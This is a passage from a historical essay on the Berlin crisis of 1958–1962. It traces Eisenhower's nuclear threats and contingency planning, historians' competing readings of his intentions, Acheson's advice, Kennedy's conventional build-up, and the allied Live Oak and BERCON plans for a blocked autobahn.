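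Eisenhower admitted that the course of action was "not entirely clear" and would depend on events. If things became serious, he said, the government would probably move to the Shenandoah Valley in Virginia, where he would recommend general war to Congress. Russell told him he didn't need to ask Congress, and later in the meeting Eisenhower assured him that in a real emergency he would go ahead without it. Eisenhower said he was convinced that the decision for all-out war would never come, but that if it did, "we must have the crust to follow through".

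These remarks call for some caution as evidence, because Eisenhower wanted to win the legislators over. In the morning meeting, Vice President Richard Nixon had said he was worried about talk that the United States was bluffing, and had asked the leaders to tell reporters that it had enough strength for the situation. A president who was bluffing would have had good reason to sound resolute in front of them. The meeting of 5 March is better evidence, because Eisenhower was speaking only to his own officials and still said much the same thing, that any fighting would lead almost directly to general war.

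By 17 March the planners had steps to fill the gap that Fulbright had found. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* describes a discussion of how the first convoy would behave. The men would carry their usual side arms, so that the other side would have to use force first, and the convoy would take photographic equipment to record what happened. One official thought reporters might ride along in correspondents' uniforms. If the East Germans or Soviets turned the convoy back, the United States might cut off trade and break diplomatic relations. Eisenhower would consider a blockade only after enough provocation to make it a reprisal.

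The next step was "local action". Eisenhower asked twice what the phrase meant before Twining told him it was a force of about one reinforced division. Twining said that if a division could not do the job, the United States had better shift to some other kind of action, and Neil McElroy, the secretary of defense, added that at that point the "fat is in the fire". Twelve days earlier, Eisenhower had estimated that opening the road would take three to four corps. By that estimate, a division would fail if the Soviet army resisted. It could only repeat the probe's test with perhaps 15,000 or more soldiers instead of a platoon.

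### What he told the public

Eisenhower told the legislators on 6 March that the United States would use force if necessary, but would not threaten the Soviets before then. He kept to this more closely than his reputation suggests. Herter made the bluntest statement behind closed doors on 10 March, when Senator Mike Mansfield asked him whether the "ultimate threat" over Berlin meant nuclear bombing. "It would have to come to that," Herter answered, explaining that the West would need one to two years to prepare for a conventional war. Livingston Merchant, another State Department official, told the senators that the response would depend on the provocation, and that only an armed attempt to expel the Western garrison would lead to nuclear war. The Senate released the testimony only in 1982, when The Press published a Reuters report, *U.S. had A-bomb plan to keep Berlin* (1982).

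The day after Herter's testimony, a reporter at a news conference asked Eisenhower whether he would use nuclear war to defend Berlin. "Well, I don't know how you could free anything with nuclear weapons," he replied, according to the transcript, *The President's News Conference* (1959). He had already said that the United States was "certainly not going to fight a ground war in Europe", so Peter Lisagor of the *Chicago Daily News* asked whether there was anything in between. Eisenhower said he had not called nuclear war a complete impossibility, only said that it could not free anything. He said that nobody throws hand grenades around the streets to protect people from thugs, and that hundreds of nuclear explosions might do something terrible to the whole Northern Hemisphere. He added that the United States would do what was necessary to protect itself and would never back down on its rights.

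Eisenhower called nuclear weapons useless for the purpose and nuclear war self-defeating, then declined to rule it out. This was an odd way to make a nuclear threat, but a careful Soviet reader could infer one. If Eisenhower would neither retreat nor fight on the ground, and the Soviet Union forced the issue, only nuclear war was left. When another reporter asked whether American ground forces could handle a small "brush fire" conflict, he said that if they couldn't, "you have got to think in much, much bigger terms".

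Five days later, he set out his position in a more orderly way on television. In his *Radio and Television Report to the American People* (1959), he described the choices as giving up the city, facing the possibility of war, or negotiating. He said that giving it up would make every ally doubt American promises. He accepted that a global war could destroy civilisation, but argued that firmness made war less likely and that retreat would only encourage more pressure. He said the United States would "not retreat one inch" and was ready for a meeting of foreign ministers and, if that went well, a summit in the summer.

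In the second half of the address he described the bombers of the Strategic Air Command and showed viewers a chart of 41 types of missile, 17 of them already in service. He never said any of these would be used over Berlin, but he discussed the city and the missiles in the same half hour, and both the American public and the Soviet government could make the connection.

### Why he wanted no bigger army

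Throughout these weeks Eisenhower was cutting the army by 30,000 men. Reporters and legislators kept asking why he was doing this in a crisis that might end in war. He first answered that full mobilisation might give him two or three more divisions against 175 Soviet ones. "What would you do with more ground forces in Europe?" he asked the reporters on 11 March. He said that if Congress forced another 55,000 soldiers on him, he supposed he would put them somewhere "nice to keep them out of the way".

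His other reasons were time and money. He believed that the Soviets would produce one crisis after another for years, hoping the United States would exhaust itself by overreacting to each. If every alarm led to more troops, the country would become a "garrison state", with its economy and many of its young men under military direction. He told the congressional leaders that mobilising the nation's resources would be the most disastrous thing that could happen. He told reporters that those who wanted more soldiers should have the courage to ask for the taxes. Nixon added that mobilising or putting forces on alert would frighten the allies.

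Mobilisation had been central to the 1954 policy as a way to persuade Moscow that the United States was serious. By refusing to mobilise before the deadline, Eisenhower gave up one of his more visible signals. Fulbright said that his constituents did not understand intercontinental missiles but did understand 30,000 soldiers, and a Soviet leader might have judged American resolve in the same way. But a few extra divisions might have suggested to Khrushchev that Eisenhower was preparing after all for a ground war around Berlin, which the Soviet Union would have won.

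### The argument over his intentions

Historians have read this record in at least four ways. Marc Trachtenberg, in *History and Strategy* (1991) and *A Constructed Peace* (1999), holds that the threat was real. The best evidence for this is that Eisenhower was consistent in private. In 1953 he twice sent officials away for proposing a slow response. In 1959 he told his advisers that almost any fighting would become general war, and he rejected slower forms of pressure because the city would not survive them. His forces also fitted the threat, since he had spent years building a military that relied on nuclear weapons and had no large conventional army to fall back on if he decided against using them.

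Campbell Craig, in *Destroying the Village* (1998), agrees that Eisenhower wanted everyone to believe any war with the Soviet Union would become all-out, but thinks he did this to avoid war altogether. If limited war were an option, generals and diplomats would be tempted to try it, and it would escalate. By ruling it out, Eisenhower left both Khrushchev and his own advisers to choose between talks and all-out war, and he trusted them to choose talks. This explains why an extra division shocked him and why he treated the crisis with such deliberate calm, which both look strange if the threat was simply a plan. He also had doubts about the war plan. He told the congressional leaders that the United States suffered from "an excess of power", and that nobody knew what would happen if it dropped all the bombs in its plan on Russia, when a few test explosions were already causing worry about radioactive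 strontium.

Craig's reading is hard to reconcile with the meeting of 17 March, where Eisenhower listened to a discussion of reprisals, blockades and a division on the autobahn, and asked for clearer definitions. He is unlikely to have done that if he wanted no middle options. He also told the world's press that nuclear weapons could not free anything, which he had little reason to say if he wanted Khrushchev to think nuclear war was inevitable.

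William Burr gives more weight to those middle steps. In "Avoiding the Slippery Slope" (1994), a study of the first months of the crisis, he argues that Eisenhower moved away from the automatic escalation of the 1954 policy. The January interval, the cameras and the reprisals all support him. Eisenhower had also ruled out a long airlift in 1953, but on 6 March his defense secretary, McElroy, told the congressional leaders, with Eisenhower present, that the Pentagon was studying an airlift as a fallback and familiarising its crews with Tempelhof airfield in West Berlin. Coleman's account weakens Burr's case a little, because if Eisenhower never regarded the old policy as binding, he had less to move away from.

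Burr and Trachtenberg are mostly describing different stages of the same escalation. Between 1954 and March 1959, Eisenhower let his planners add several steps before the start of serious fighting, but almost none after it. The only step beyond the single division was still general war, and McElroy's remark about the fat and the fire suggests that everyone in the room knew this. A Soviet leader therefore had more chances to stop than under the 1954 policy, but would have faced much the same danger if he pressed on past all of them.

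The journalist Evan Thomas goes further than any of these historians. In *Ike's Bluff*, he argues that Eisenhower kept the peace by embracing a weapon he could never use. As a young officer, Eisenhower had been so good at poker that he reportedly gave it up to stop taking his friends' money. *A New Look at the New Look*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, sensibly objects that Eisenhower's record is so large and contradictory that a writer can treat his peaceful remarks as sincere and his warlike ones as an act, or the reverse. The reviewer also raises the less flattering possibility that Eisenhower kept incompatible ideas separate in his mind and dealt with the contradictions only when he had to.

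A person who bluffs has normally already decided to back down if challenged. The March memoranda don't show that Eisenhower had decided to back down, even privately, or that he had decided to launch a nuclear war. He had decided not to give up West Berlin, and he strongly expected that this would be enough. When Fulbright asked what would come after the rifle shots, Eisenhower had no answer, and I would not infer from his silence that he was hiding one.

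### Talking past the deadline

Eisenhower told the legislators on 6 March that he saw very little chance of a good settlement with the Soviets. He expected nothing from Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, who he said "merely sits and glowers" until orders arrive from Moscow. But he thought talks would gain time and ease the tension, and that their main advantage was to keep the existing arrangements in place past Khrushchev's deadline.

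The foreign ministers' conference opened in Geneva on 11 May 1959 and was still in progress when the Soviet deadline of 27 May passed, with Soviet officers still at the checkpoints. The Soviet delegation then tried to bring back a time limit by proposing a temporary agreement on West Berlin that would last for a fixed period. Eisenhower rejected the idea on 18 June. According to the *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1959) for that day, he said that any fixed period after which Western rights would lapse was really an ultimatum. He would consider a limit only if it depended on some other event that did not endanger the West Berliners.

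Eisenhower was also exchanging secret messages with Khrushchev. He found the tone of Khrushchev's reply conciliatory, while Herter, who had succeeded Dulles as secretary of state, saw little in it to build on. The foreign ministers recessed for about three weeks, came back in July and went home on 5 August without an agreement.

Khrushchev finally withdrew his demand during his tour of the United States that September, after two days of talks with Eisenhower at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. In return, Eisenhower agreed that negotiations over Berlin should not go on indefinitely. He gave up no rights, but he accepted that the city's future was a proper subject for a summit.

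Eisenhower had little to offer at the summit. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Herter* describes a French paper of six principles on Berlin, which the French said Western leaders had agreed to in December 1959. Herter told Eisenhower that the position in the American records was less rigid. Eisenhower replied that he believed he had already ruled out any surrender of American rights.

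On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. At the Paris summit two weeks later, Khrushchev demanded an apology, Eisenhower refused, and the meeting collapsed before they could discuss Berlin. Thomas blames the flight for wrecking Eisenhower's last and best attempt at better relations with Moscow. That may be true of disarmament, but the two governments were still far apart on Berlin before the flight. Afterwards, George and Smoke write, the Soviets made it clear that they were only waiting for a new American president before reopening the crisis.

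## What did Kennedy change in the summer of 1961?

Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna on 3 and 4 June 1961, less than two months after an American-backed invasion of Cuba had failed at the Bay of Pigs. After lunch on the second day, he asked to speak to Khrushchev again in private. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kennedy said that Soviet policy towards East Germany was Khrushchev's decision, but that a peace treaty was a separate matter from the right of access to Berlin. Khrushchev continued to link the two. He said that if the United States insisted on its rights after a treaty and violated East Germany's borders, "force would be met by force".

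Khrushchev offered an interim agreement instead. Kennedy asked whether Western troops could stay in Berlin under it, with free access. Khrushchev said they could stay for six months but would then have to leave. He added that token contingents, including Soviet ones, might remain under an agreement registered with the United Nations, with the GDR controlling the access routes. If the United States refused the interim agreement, he would sign a separate peace treaty in December. Kennedy ended the conversation by saying that it would be a cold winter.

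This repeated Khrushchev's ultimatum of 1958. He also handed over a written version, the *Aide-mémoire from Nikita Khrushchev to John F. Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1961), which again proposed a treaty and a "free city". A source told reporters that month that Khrushchev had "imposed no cut-off date" in the talks, according to the newspaper report *No Deadline On Berlin By Russia*. The American record contradicts this, so the source either did not know about the last conversation or was playing it down.

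Washington took until 17 July to answer the aide-mémoire. A White House note of 21 July, *Memorandum for the President* (1961), concluded that "no one was really riding herd" on the reply. Meanwhile Dean Acheson, Truman's former secretary of state, who was advising Kennedy from outside the government, had written a plan for the whole crisis.

### Acheson's argument

Acheson thought West Berlin was still free because the Soviet Union feared that interfering would lead to nuclear war. If Khrushchev was now preparing to interfere, he must be less afraid. American power to devastate the Soviet Union had not declined in the past two years, Acheson wrote in *Report by Dean Acheson*, so Khrushchev must have come to think the United States was less willing to use it.

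He then rejected two common proposals. One was to repeat the nuclear threat, which would achieve nothing because if Khrushchev had not believed the last threat, he had no reason to believe another. The other was to send a small convoy, as Eisenhower had planned. The East Germans might let the convoy through and go on controlling all other traffic, or they might turn it back. The United States would then try protests, economic pressure and perhaps a battalion, and after that only nuclear war would be left. If the president did start one, Khrushchev would learn that the president had been willing to do so only when it was too late for that knowledge to deter him.

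Acheson therefore thought the United States had to change Khrushchev's mind months before anyone blocked a road to West Berlin, and that only real and expensive preparations could do that. He wanted to bring American units in Europe up to full strength, send more of them, shorten the time the reserves needed to get ready, and prepare the navy to turn back Soviet ships. He also proposed putting bombers on higher alert, possibly building fallout shelters, and having NATO countries agree in advance to cut off trade with the Soviet bloc. He wanted plans for a large, lasting rise in defence spending because Soviet leaders "must even now bitterly regret" the increase that had followed their support for the Korean War.

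Like Eisenhower in 1959, he warned that the Soviets would easily recognise anything phoney. He advised the government not to hide or dramatise its preparations, and to attribute them to general world tensions rather than to Berlin alone, since Khrushchev would find it harder to back down from an open challenge.

Acheson was more flexible about the rubber stamp than the existing plans, which allowed American drivers to identify themselves to East German officials but not to let the officials stamp their papers. He proposed to announce in advance that East Germans could do whatever Soviet officers had done, and nothing more. He expected the British to give way on the stamp anyway, and thought conceding it early would harm the West less than abandoning it during a crisis. The United States would then resist any change in the procedure, however minor, but would no longer object to East Germans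 carrying it out. By 21 July, Acheson was reporting that Dean Rusk, the new secretary of state, was ready to accept this, according to a White House agenda titled *Berlin* (1961).

### Had Khrushchev stopped believing?

Acheson inferred Khrushchev's beliefs from his actions, but American intelligence officers had recently reached nearly the opposite conclusion. On 13 June the CIA's *Soviet and Other Reactions to Various Courses of Action Regarding Berlin* (1961) said that events since 1958 had almost certainly led Soviet leaders to considerably raise their estimate of how far the United States would go to defend the city. If so, Khrushchev was renewing his demands even though he took American resolve more seriously than when he first made them.

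Khrushchev may have started from a very low estimate of the chance that the United States would fight. A second study, the CIA's *Soviet and Other Reactions to Possible US Courses of Action With Respect to Berlin* (11 July 1961), said Soviet leaders had earlier persuaded themselves that the United States almost certainly would not fight a general war over Berlin. It also judged that they saw their own growing strength as a reason for the United States to be more cautious. Acheson had measured only the damage the United States could do to the Soviet Union, not the damage it would suffer in return. A president who stands to lose more cities has a stronger reason not to fight, and Khrushchev could see this without thinking that Kennedy was weak.

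Khrushchev may also have wanted the city more than before. Acheson's report listed five Soviet objectives, taken from Ambassador Thompson, and the first was to stabilise the East German regime. In the earlier example, a challenger with twice as much to gain accepted nearly twice the risk of war. If the flight of East Germans had doubled what Khrushchev stood to gain, he would have pressed much harder even if his opinion of the Americans had not changed.

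Kennedy had put both explanations to Khrushchev in Vienna. He said that either Khrushchev did not think the United States was serious, or the situation around Berlin was so unsatisfactory to the Soviet Union that it had to do something drastic. Acheson hardly considers the second explanation in his report.

Acheson's preparations might have worked whether Khrushchev was testing American will or trying to save East Germany, since a higher risk of war should eventually stop even a challenger with a lot to gain. But Acheson also held that talks would be worse than useless until Khrushchev had changed his mind about American will. If Khrushchev's main problem was East Germany's collapse, the two sides might have had something to discuss right away.

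### The secret decision

Acheson wanted the president to decide in secret, before any preparations began, that he would accept nuclear war rather than give in to the Soviet demands. Without that decision, he wrote, the policy would be a bluff, and Khrushchev might call it. Worse, the preparations might convince the Soviet government that war was coming and lead it to strike first, even though the president had never meant to fight.

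Acheson refused to give odds on his plan. He saw a "substantial chance" that it would make Khrushchev back down and a "substantial possibility" that it would end in war. He said it was self-deception to describe a bluff over Berlin as a calculated risk, because nobody could calculate the risk.

Khrushchev could not be deterred by a decision he knew nothing about. Acheson answered that the decision would show in the quality of the preparations, because Americans had "little capacity for deceiving others". This is plausible up to a point. Congress does not vote billions of dollars just for show, and officials who expect a war probably prepare for one more thoroughly. But the extra divisions would look the same to a Soviet observer whatever the president had privately decided.

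A secret resolution is also easy to abandon. Schelling's buyer has made it impossible for himself to pay more, but a president who secretly decides in July to fight can still change his mind if the road to West Berlin is closed in December.

A later account by McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, makes Acheson's own view less certain. In *Danger and Survival* (1988), Bundy recalled that Kennedy asked Acheson at what point he would have to use nuclear weapons. Acheson advised him to think about it carefully and privately, decide well before the time came, and tell nobody what he had decided. Bundy's interpretation, written more than 25 years later, was that Acheson thought the right choice in the end might be to accept defeat. If Bundy was right, Acheson could have tolerated the bluff his report condemned, as long as only the president knew it was a bluff.

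The minutes of Kennedy's July meetings record many decisions about soldiers and money, but no decision to accept nuclear war.

### The case for talking first

Acheson presented his report to the National Security Council on 29 June. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1961) shows Kennedy asking several awkward questions, including what would happen if each side's military build-up provoked the other's. Acheson agreed that this was very important and said the plans should avoid it as far as possible. Kennedy also asked what he should say if Khrushchev proposed a summit that summer. Acheson suggested starting with talks at a lower level, for which there were plenty of "elderly unemployed" people like himself, and said he could easily talk for three months without negotiating anything.

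Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, thought this was badly inadequate. He gave Kennedy his objections in early July and described them in his memoir *A Thousand Days* (1965). He argued that the planners were concentrating on military operations and neglecting politics, as they had before the Bay of Pigs. They had prepared for one event, a blocked road, and had named no political aim beyond keeping the current access procedures. They were also asking the president to commit himself to nuclear war without telling him what that would involve.

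Schlesinger had help from Henry Kissinger, then a part-time White House consultant. Kissinger had warned Kennedy that Berlin's fate was "the touchstone for the future of the North Atlantic Community", in a passage quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Thinking Global*. The critics did not propose to give up the city, but they wanted Kennedy to know his negotiating terms before he decided what he would be willing to destroy in a war.

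On 8 July, at his family's house in Hyannis Port, Kennedy met Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor, now his military adviser. According to the editorial note to Taylor's *Memorandum From the President's Military Representative (Taylor) to President Kennedy* (1961), Schlesinger's reservations had impressed Kennedy, who decided to ask Acheson for a political programme as well. The note relies on Schlesinger's memoir, and the editors found no other full record of the meeting. But Acheson did write the programme, and he sent it to Rusk at the end of the month.

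The CIA's July estimate gave the critics some of their best evidence. It predicted that the Soviet government would demand more, and be readier to let talks fail, if they began after its prestige had been openly challenged. If talks began earlier, the Soviets might accept a fairly harmless agreement that spared both sides a dramatic defeat. Acheson also thought Khrushchev could retreat more easily before signing a treaty, but wanted the military preparations to come first.

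The White House agenda of 21 July proposed a middle course in which Kennedy would quietly ask the Soviet government for an understanding that the East Germans would keep the existing access procedures after a treaty. He would do this while the Soviets were still absorbing the news of a large American defence increase. The State Department liked the idea, but the agenda warned that it was likely to die of "bureaucratic anemia". On 14 August, after the GDR had closed the border in Berlin, Bundy reported in his *Memorandum from the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs* (Bundy, 1961) that Kennedy's immediate staff unanimously wanted an American initiative for negotiations within a week or ten days.

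### Eight divisions

At Hyannis Port, McNamara agreed to draw up military plans on the assumption that the United States would not rely mainly on atomic weapons at the start of a fight with Soviet forces in Europe. Eisenhower had told legislators in March 1959 that any major use of force would involve atomic weapons.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff were less interested in shifting the balance toward non-nuclear forces. They proposed an $11 billion long-term build-up that gave only about 10% of the money to ground forces. Kennedy's staff suggested that he support McNamara, who was trying to make the Chiefs concentrate on non-nuclear forces.

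The main argument at the National Security Council on 19 July was about timing. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Minutes of the National Security Council Meeting*, Acheson wanted Kennedy to decide at once to declare a national emergency and start calling up reserves no later than September. McNamara did not want to commit to a date and end up with a large body of reservists with nothing to do. Kennedy kept the two men talking until Acheson accepted that McNamara's flexible timetable would be fast enough.

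The council agreed to create a ready force of six Army and two Marine divisions in the United States. In a worsening crisis, Kennedy could send up to six divisions to Europe and call up reserve divisions to replace them. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon wanted it to be clear that Kennedy was preparing to deploy the troops but had not decided to. Kennedy strongly agreed, and the council told its staff to stress the word "capability" when reporting the decisions. Much of the work consisted of filling gaps in existing divisions, although the Wilson Center's *From Plowshares to Swords* describes all eight as new. Three of the Army's divisions needed more men before they would be ready for combat in December.

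Kennedy announced the programme on television on 25 July, in the speech published as *The Berlin Crisis* (Kennedy, 1961). He asked Congress for an additional $3.25 billion for the armed forces, of which $1.8 billion would buy non-nuclear weapons, ammunition and equipment. The Army would grow from 875,000 to about a million men, the Navy by 29,000 and the Air Force by 63,000. He would double and then triple the number of men drafted each month. He also asked for $207 million for civil defence, mainly to find and stock fallout shelters. Congress soon authorised him to call up to 250,000 reservists to active duty. He called up roughly 150,000 in the following months, and the Army sent about 40,000 more troops to Europe.

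Several cabinet members had wanted to raise taxes as well, so that the public would feel it was taking part in the crisis. Kennedy was tempted, but he feared slowing the economic recovery and put off the question until January.

### A wider choice

Kennedy said on television that the United States intended to have "a wider choice than humiliation or all-out nuclear action". This was the clearest break with Eisenhower, who had seen little use for options between the two. The phrase also became a good summary of flexible response, although Kennedy's government had hardly begun to work out what those options would be.

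In the speech, Kennedy said that bombers the Air Force had planned to retire would stay in service, and he told American families that he wanted them to know what to do in an attack. He answered people who called West Berlin militarily untenable by saying that Bastogne and Stalingrad had been untenable too. He offered to talk and to remove real irritants in the city, but said its freedom was not negotiable.

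Kennedy ignored nearly all the advice he had received about how to announce the military preparations. Acheson had recommended announcing them quietly and without tying them to Berlin. The CIA had warned that military measures taken early and with fanfare would make the Soviet negotiating position more rigid. Kennedy instead spoke about Berlin live from the Oval Office at ten in the evening. He did so because he needed money from Congress and, according to the Atlantic Council's *Berlin 1961*, because he had to counter a growing impression at home that he was weak in foreign affairs.

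By then Khrushchev had already announced, in early July, that he was suspending planned cuts in the Soviet forces and adding 3.1 billion roubles to the defence budget. The CIA's *Current Status of Soviet and Satellite Military Forces and Indications of Military Intentions* (1961) described these measures in September as a display of strength and readiness. A year later, in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, June 22* (Taylor), Taylor attributed the end of the Soviet troop cuts to the American reaction over Berlin. But Khrushchev announced the suspension more than two weeks before Kennedy's speech, so he could only have been responding to a reaction he expected. Taylor's explanation may be true of later steps, such as keeping conscripts in the army past their discharge date in autumn 1961. Kennedy named the Soviet budget increase as one of the reasons for his own, so the exchange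 of build-ups that had worried him in June was under way.

### Three essentials

American officials reduced the commitment in the speech to three essentials: the Western powers would keep their troops in West Berlin, they would keep their access to it, and its people would remain free, with an economy that could support them. These essentials did not cover East Berlin or the right of Berliners to cross between the two halves of the city, although the wartime agreements had placed the whole city under joint occupation. They also left out the unification of Germany, which the Western powers had treated for years as the proper solution to the Berlin problem.

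The change was partly that Kennedy spoke more openly, since Eisenhower had never proposed to fight for East Berlin either. Kennedy had told Khrushchev in Vienna that East Germany was the Soviet Union's business. At the June meeting he had doubted whether unification was worth pressing for, until Rusk suggested speaking of self-determination instead.

A commitment limited to West Berlin was easier to believe. Khrushchev might reasonably have doubted that the United States would risk its cities for East Berliners' right to take the underground to work in the western sectors. The narrower commitment also required only deterring an attack on what the United States already held, whereas changing anything in East Berlin would have required compellence, which means forcing an opponent to act.

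The drawback was that Kennedy had implied to Khrushchev what he would not fight for. The CIA estimate of 11 July had predicted that if East Germans began to fear losing their escape route through West Berlin, more of them would leave and the GDR would probably tighten its controls. Nineteen days after the speech, the GDR closed the sector boundary. This violated none of the three essentials, but West Berliners had good reason to feel that their city had lost something important.

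### Why add soldiers to a nuclear threat?

Eisenhower had seen no use for more ground forces in Europe, and in June 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave Acheson a discouraging account of what such forces could do. They estimated in *Berlin Contingency Planning* (1961) that seven divisions and four air wings could reopen the road if only East German forces resisted, an assumption they thought invalid. The Western powers would need about 50 divisions against the Soviet and East German forces available in East Germany, and would have to fight across the whole country to the Polish border.

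Even after four months of mobilisation, they did not expect to have enough troops in Europe by 31 October to restore access against rising Soviet resistance. The allies would need more than a year of full mobilisation to match Soviet numbers. The seven divisions might avoid destruction for five days, or perhaps fifteen.

Acheson built his argument on those few days. He agreed that the West could not defeat the Soviet army around Berlin, but wanted the force for a political purpose. Khrushchev might believe that a president would abandon a truck convoy, but would find it harder to believe this of several divisions. While the divisions fought, Khrushchev would have time to see where the battle was leading and stop it.

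In the example with imaginary numbers, the defender would lose 20 by giving up the city and 100 in a general war, so it accepts a 20% risk of war. Suppose it sends in a large army, which is then in danger of destruction. If the defender would now lose 60 by giving up, because it would lose the army as well as the city, it will accept a 60% risk. The challenger can foresee this and has a reason to stop before the fighting reaches that point. The army is a much larger tripwire force, but it can fight long enough for both governments to think. Deliberately starting a general war would still be irrational, because the defender would lose 100 instead of 60.

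Kennedy asked on 19 July whether the build-up would really make the nuclear threat more credible. McNamara said he thought it would, but according to the minutes "the argument was not fully developed". Later that afternoon the council generally agreed that conventional forces would create a chain of responses, with each stage leading plausibly to the next.

Two days later, Kennedy's staff sent him a CIA estimate of the likely Soviet response to stronger conventional forces in NATO. According to the covering memorandum, the estimate concluded that the build-up would make the nuclear deterrent more credible to the Soviets. Kennedy had already made his main decisions by then, so the estimate supported them but probably did not cause them.

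The CIA's longer study of 11 July reached a similar conclusion, with more reservations. It considered a package of measures, including preparations for general war and economic sanctions, so it could not show the effect of the extra soldiers alone. It judged that the package would make Soviet leaders think the West substantially more willing to fight at successively higher levels, but would leave them unsure exactly how far they could safely go. It also warned that they might mistake the lesser measures for the limit of what the United States was prepared to do.

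The same objection applies to the soldiers. A government that spends $1.8 billion on ways to avoid using nuclear weapons may look anxious not to use them, and some European allies drew that conclusion. The American argument works only if Khrushchev expected a large battle to get out of control. If he thought both sides could fight for two weeks and then stop, the new divisions would have made a limited war over Berlin less frightening to him. The American estimates were forecasts of Soviet opinion, made without access to Soviet leaders' private discussions.

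The plan also depended on the allies. On 18 July Kennedy asked whether he could use the additional divisions effectively if the allies did not strengthen their own forces. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told him he could not, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting on Berlin* (1961). Khrushchev had promised to sign his treaty in December. McNamara and the Chiefs said that if the allies did their part, NATO would be ready by 1 January 1962 to fight without nuclear weapons on a scale that would show determination and gain some time for negotiation.

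Nobody had properly studied how the new divisions would fight. According to the White House agenda of 21 July, the Joint Chiefs said they could not study a substantial non-nuclear ground action in Europe because Eisenhower's national security policy, which Kennedy had not yet replaced, prohibited one.

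## How was a blocked road supposed to lead to nuclear war, and did the allies agree?

Kennedy asked Congress for more soldiers in July 1961, before anyone had worked out what they would do if the road to Berlin closed. That autumn his officials arranged the possible responses in a sequence, beginning with a few trucks and ending in general war. They then spent a year trying to get the allies, and their own commander in Europe, to accept that sequence.

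### Three sets of plans

The oldest planning group was Live Oak, a secret American, British and French staff formed in April 1959. According to an American account in the National Archives, the three foreign ministers set it up in Paris on the recommendation of Lauris Norstad, an American air force general. They assigned the British and French ambassadors in Washington and a senior State Department official to supervise it. Norstad led Live Oak while also commanding the American forces in Europe and, as Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), NATO's forces there.

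Live Oak's officers planned small operations by the three powers with rights in Berlin. *August*, by the US European Command (EUCOM), describes the basic idea as an armed probe to test Soviet resolve, with a corps-size force standing by to rescue it. In 1961 the staff moved to the grounds of SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Europe, and West German officers joined it as liaison. According to NATO (2011), the move was meant to keep Live Oak's plans consistent with the alliance's and make it easier to hand over command in a crisis. The move also helped Washington ask for more troops. According to EUCOM, the other NATO members were shown the Berlin plans along with tables of the land, sea and air forces each would have to supply.

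NATO had its own plans in case Live Oak's failed. Pedlow (2011), in *Military Planning for Berlin Emergency (1961-1968)*, describes two series. Norstad's BERCON ("Berlin contingency") plans covered ground and air action along the access routes and a possible nuclear demonstration. The MARCON plans, drawn up by NATO's Atlantic commander, called for naval pressure on the Soviet bloc worldwide.

The third set came from the Pentagon, where Paul Nitze ran the office of international security affairs. After the GDR closed the border in Berlin, his staff wrote out every Soviet move they could think of, with Western replies and Soviet replies to those. The result took up so much paper that somebody called it the "Horse Blanket" (Burr, 2010, *More Dubious Secrets*). The staff cut it down to a "Pony Blanket" and then, in early October, to a few pages known as "Poodle Blanket", which set out a "preferred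 sequence" of actions. Kennedy sent these pages to Norstad on 20 October 1961, and three days later they became National Security Action Memorandum 109 (NSAM 109).

In the letter that went with the plan, Kennedy told Norstad he wanted graduated responses to any denial of access, to keep Western rights and preserve the alliance. He wanted each response to last long enough for the next to be ready, and he warned against "going off half-cocked". He considered non-nuclear forces as important as measures that made the nuclear deterrent more credible, and repeated the July argument that a readiness to fight without nuclear weapons would make the nuclear threat easier to believe. He also asked Norstad to explain in detail how he would control nuclear weapons if the allies used only a few of them.

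### A convoy stops on the autobahn

Two documents describe what the West might have done if East German guards had stopped an American convoy on the autobahn and Soviet officers had refused to help. One is a draft that Norstad (1961) sent to Kennedy that November. The other, the State Department's *Report by the Military Sub-Group of the Washington Ambassadorial Group*, is a version of the four phases that American, British, French and West German officials discussed in September 1962.

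In Phase I the three powers would find out whether the other side was prepared to use force. They would tell the Soviet government that a military convoy was coming, publicise it widely and send it up the road. Norstad thought they would probably choose either a battalion or a smaller force called Free Style C, which had 120 men and 27 vehicles, including a bulldozer and two armoured cars. Its commander could break through an obstacle, or drive around it if he stayed on the autobahn and its verges, but he could not fire first. If the other side fired at his men, they could shoot back in order to withdraw. The mission would succeed even if he had to turn round, as long as he had shown beyond doubt that the communists were blocking the road, preferably with soldiers.

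Norstad accepted that the enemy might destroy the convoy, carry the fighting into NATO territory or attack West Berlin, and that the West might enlarge the battle by sending a larger force to rescue the convoy. But he thought the enemy would probably just stop the convoy.

Phase II was pressure short of an attack. The allies would protest in Moscow, restrict travel by Soviet-bloc officials, interfere with the bloc's shipping and build up to a complete trade embargo. Norstad also suggested that Kennedy could announce that he would land in West Berlin within about 12 hours, perhaps with the French president and the British prime minister, to talk to Khrushchev face to face.

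Meanwhile, the NATO countries would mobilise. In the 1962 version, the officials were in no hurry to leave this phase, because they thought that intensive mobilisation might be the best way to change Soviet policy and that sanctions would need time to work. They also wanted to give the Soviet government chances to back down, and even to help it hide the retreat. They could not say how long the phase would last. If the blockade was total and the Soviets reacted violently to the pressure, the allies might have to start fighting before they were ready.

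If the road stayed closed, the allies would begin Phase III by choosing a non-nuclear operation from NATO's catalogue. In March 1962 Norstad's headquarters, SHAPE, listed the BERCON plans in *Berlin Contingency Planning* and gave a frank opinion of each.

| Plan | Operation | SHAPE's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha One | Fighters escort transport planes in the air corridors and attack anything that fires on them | Works only if the Soviets choose not to commit enough force to defeat it |
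| Alpha Two | A major air battle over East Germany, with attacks on airfields there and in other Soviet-allied states | Excellent chance of winning air superiority for a time, but a "dangerously high probability" of a major Soviet reaction |
| Bravo | About five small nuclear air bursts on military targets | Almost no military gain, and a "highly questionable" political effect |
| Charlie One | One reinforced division seizes a strip of land along the autobahn | Easier to supply and justify, but fights ahead of NATO's defensive positions |
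| Charlie Two | Two divisions cut off an area east of Kassel | Good chance of early success, but less political effect than the larger attacks |
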